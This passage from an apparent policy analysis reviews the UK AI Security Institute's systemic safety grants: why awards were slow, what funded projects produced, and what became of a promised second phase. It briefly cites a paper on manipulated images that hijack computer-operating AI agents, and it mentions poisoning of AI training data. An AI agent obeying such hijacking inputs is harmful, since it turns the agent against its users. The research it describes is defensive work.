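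The general election probably explains part of the long wait. Rishi Sunak called it on the day Donelan announced the grants in Seoul. British civil servants generally avoid launching new schemes during a campaign, so AISI would have struggled to open the call before the vote on 4 July.

But the campaign covers only 43 of the 146 days, and the other 103 passed under the new government. Kyle had to decide whether to keep a scheme he had inherited, and he may not have got to it quickly while learning about the rest of his department. This is an inference from the dates, since neither AISI nor the government seems to have publicly explained the delay.

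AISI also had a good deal left to prepare. The May guidance gave the approximate number of grants, the partners and the basic rules on who could apply. By October AISI had added a list of topics, separate cost rules for businesses and universities, and instructions for reviewers. Some of this was necessary because AISI had chosen to use UKRI's peer review system. There is no record of how long the peer review took to set up.

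Peer review was fairly quick once applications had closed. AISI planned to take about nine and a half weeks from the deadline to the decisions, including less than three weeks for the first sift. But 188 days had already passed between the announcement and the deadline.

Those nine weeks allowed AISI to get opinions from more than 150 people outside AISI and UKRI. The winning applications cover court judgments, telecoms networks, self-driving cars and ships, and a small team of AI specialists could hardly have judged all of these well. AISI also wanted to fund groups it knew little about. Relying on its own contacts would have been faster, but AISI would mostly have found people it already knew.

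### What "fast" meant

The label "fast grants" raised expectations that the programme was unlikely to meet. It recalls Fast Grants, a private fund set up in 2020 that promised Covid-19 researchers a decision within days. AISI's programme was much slower, and its May guidance contained no dates or explanation of what would be fast.

The most generous reading is that "fast" referred to the work of applying. AISI asked only the shortlisted teams for detailed budgets, which saved more than 200 others some paperwork. By October, "fast" was no longer in the programme's title, although at least one grantee kept using the old name.

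The assessment looks quick compared with that of the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s next scheme, the Challenge Fund. AISI allows up to 12 weeks to consider an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then typically spend four to six weeks on a full proposal, AISI takes up to 12 more weeks to decide, and the project starts within four weeks of both sides signing an agreement. This adds up to as much as 34 weeks, not counting any gap between the decision and the signing. When the UK government launched the fund, it promised results within 12 weeks, which covers only the first stage.

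An applicant to the Challenge Fund could therefore wait 30 weeks for a decision. AISI announced the systemic awards between 11 and 24 weeks after the deadline. The Challenge Fund's figures are upper limits that AISI may often beat, but they suggest that outside peer review was not why the systemic programme was slow.

The Alignment Project is a similar case. AISI announced the fund's first grants about seven months after launching it, despite receiving more than 800 applications. If the systemic call had opened on the day Donelan announced it and the rest of the process had taken as long as it did, AISI would have named the winners four to seven months later.

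The delay mattered by the government's own reasoning, because it had said in May 2024 that it wanted to start this research "now before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed". When the call opened, AISI asked for work on risks that would arise in the next two to five years, a period that began in October 2026. Projects that started in spring 2025 and lasted 12 months would have finished only about six months before that period began. Their findings could still be useful in time, but larger follow-up studies would have to run while the risks were already appearing.

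### What the projects have produced

The most substantial result probably connected to the programme is the Alan Turing Institute's February 2026 report on AI and disinformation. Its subject closely matches the institute's grant on disinformation during security incidents, and Sam Stockwell, one of the three grant holders, spoke for the research. The two news stories about the report do not mention the grant, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

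The researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident involving AI. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports that they identified at least 15 major crises around the world since July 2024 in which AI had helped to spread false or harmful information. The methods included deepfakes, networks of automated accounts that imitate people, and attempts to corrupt the data AI models learn from.

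Their account of the Southport murders of July 2024 is more detailed. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* describes how Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect, was built with a service that advertised AI-generated content as a source of passive income. Someone had also used AI to repackage articles to make them look more credible. The researchers concluded that the motive was mainly money, because sensational stories attract readers and so bring in advertising revenue.

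The researchers therefore recommended that Ofcom, the communications regulator, examine these incentives in a consultation on fraudulent advertising planned for summer 2026. If advertisers stopped paying for such pages, people would have less reason to make them, whichever AI model wrote the text. This approach fits AISI's original description of systemic safety, and it is the kind of promising mitigation that phase one was supposed to find.

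The researchers also proposed a pop-up warning that chatbots are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, wrongly labelled a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, and the false claim got two million views. It also labelled a deepfake image of the December 2025 Bondi Beach shooting as real. The researchers asked the government to set thresholds for when an AI-driven information threat needs an official response, and to agree in advance how AI companies would share data.

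The evidence shows how AI gets into these crises more clearly than how much difference it makes. A list of 15 events can't show how many people would have believed the same rumours without AI, and the researchers wrote only that their evidence "suggests" AI-generated misinformation played a role after Southport. There is no public sign yet that Ofcom or ministers have adopted the researchers' recommendations.

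Adel Bibi's project at Oxford has the clearest documentary link to the programme. *MIP against Agent* (2025), a paper on how manipulated images can hijack AI agents that operate a computer, acknowledges the "UK AISI Fast Grant" for supporting Bibi. The Oxford team had said it would study exactly this topic. But the paper first appeared in March 2025, within weeks of the earliest date on which AISI could have announced the award, so much of the research probably predates the money. The paper also acknowledges many other funders, so the programme deserves only part of the credit.

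The evidence in the third case is weaker. PRIV-LOC, a project led by Shoaib Ehsan at Southampton with partners in London and Queensland, aimed to assess and reduce the privacy risks of AI models that can work out where someone took a photograph. Ehsan is an author of *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), which matches the first half of that plan almost word for word. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which presents a way to reduce such location leaks, already cites the 2025 paper. However, the match of author and subject is the only evidence that the grant paid for Ehsan's paper.

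For other projects, the public evidence is still mostly plans. Caitlin Bentley's team at King's set out to design simulated emergencies for people who supervise autonomous ships and underwater robots, so that experienced operators keep their skills. The team also hoped to show that newcomers might not need qualifications that now take decades of training or experience. These aims are in some tension. Before anyone lowered the entry requirements, the simulations would have to show that quickly trained operators cope with a failing system about as well as experienced ones, which is a lot to establish with a one-year grant.

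It is still early to count publications. Most of the projects probably ended in the first half of 2026, and academic papers often take a year or more to appear after the research is done.

### What happened to phase two

The AI Safety Institute told applicants that it expected to use the results of phase one to guide its funding decisions in phase two, so a proper second round could hardly have begun before spring 2026, when the first projects were due to finish.

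Neither AISI nor DSIT appears to have opened that round or announced its cancellation. If AISI had invited applications in June 2026 and worked at its previous pace, it would have named the winners between October and late December. The lack of awards by early December 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that the round never opened than the lack of a call for applications.

Werner gives a different account in his update. He claims that DSIT confirmed a second phase in July 2025, worth £4 million to £4.5 million, with a call expected that October and decisions by early 2026, and that findings from the first projects went into an AISI report in summer 2025. He cites no source for any of this, and no official announcement seems to support it. The timing is also odd, since the projects were then only a few months old and AISI had planned to learn from their results first. Cummings wrote in March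 2026 that larger awards were still planned, but gave no date.

AISI may also have moved the money into a later fund. It opened the £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, around the time it was announcing the systemic awards, and £5 million is close to the £4.5 million left over. But the similar amounts prove little, because the government presented the Challenge Fund as new, and AISI launched it before the systemic projects could have produced any results to guide it. Even if the money did move, the Challenge Fund was not the second phase that AISI had described to applicants.

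Some of the unsuccessful teams may have sought funding elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's FAQ for the Alignment Project covers whether applicants rejected from the "Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme" could reuse their applications. AISI was evidently still calling the first round "Phase 1", but the question is not evidence that the Alignment Project replaced the Systemic Safety programme.

AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of the programme either, or a list of what the projects produced. It should have the material for both, because grantees had to send it quarterly reports and a final report. Outsiders therefore have to search for results project by project. Bibi's paper uses the name that AISI had dropped by October 2024, and King's calls the awards "Systematic AI Safety grants", so a search for the programme's official title would miss both.
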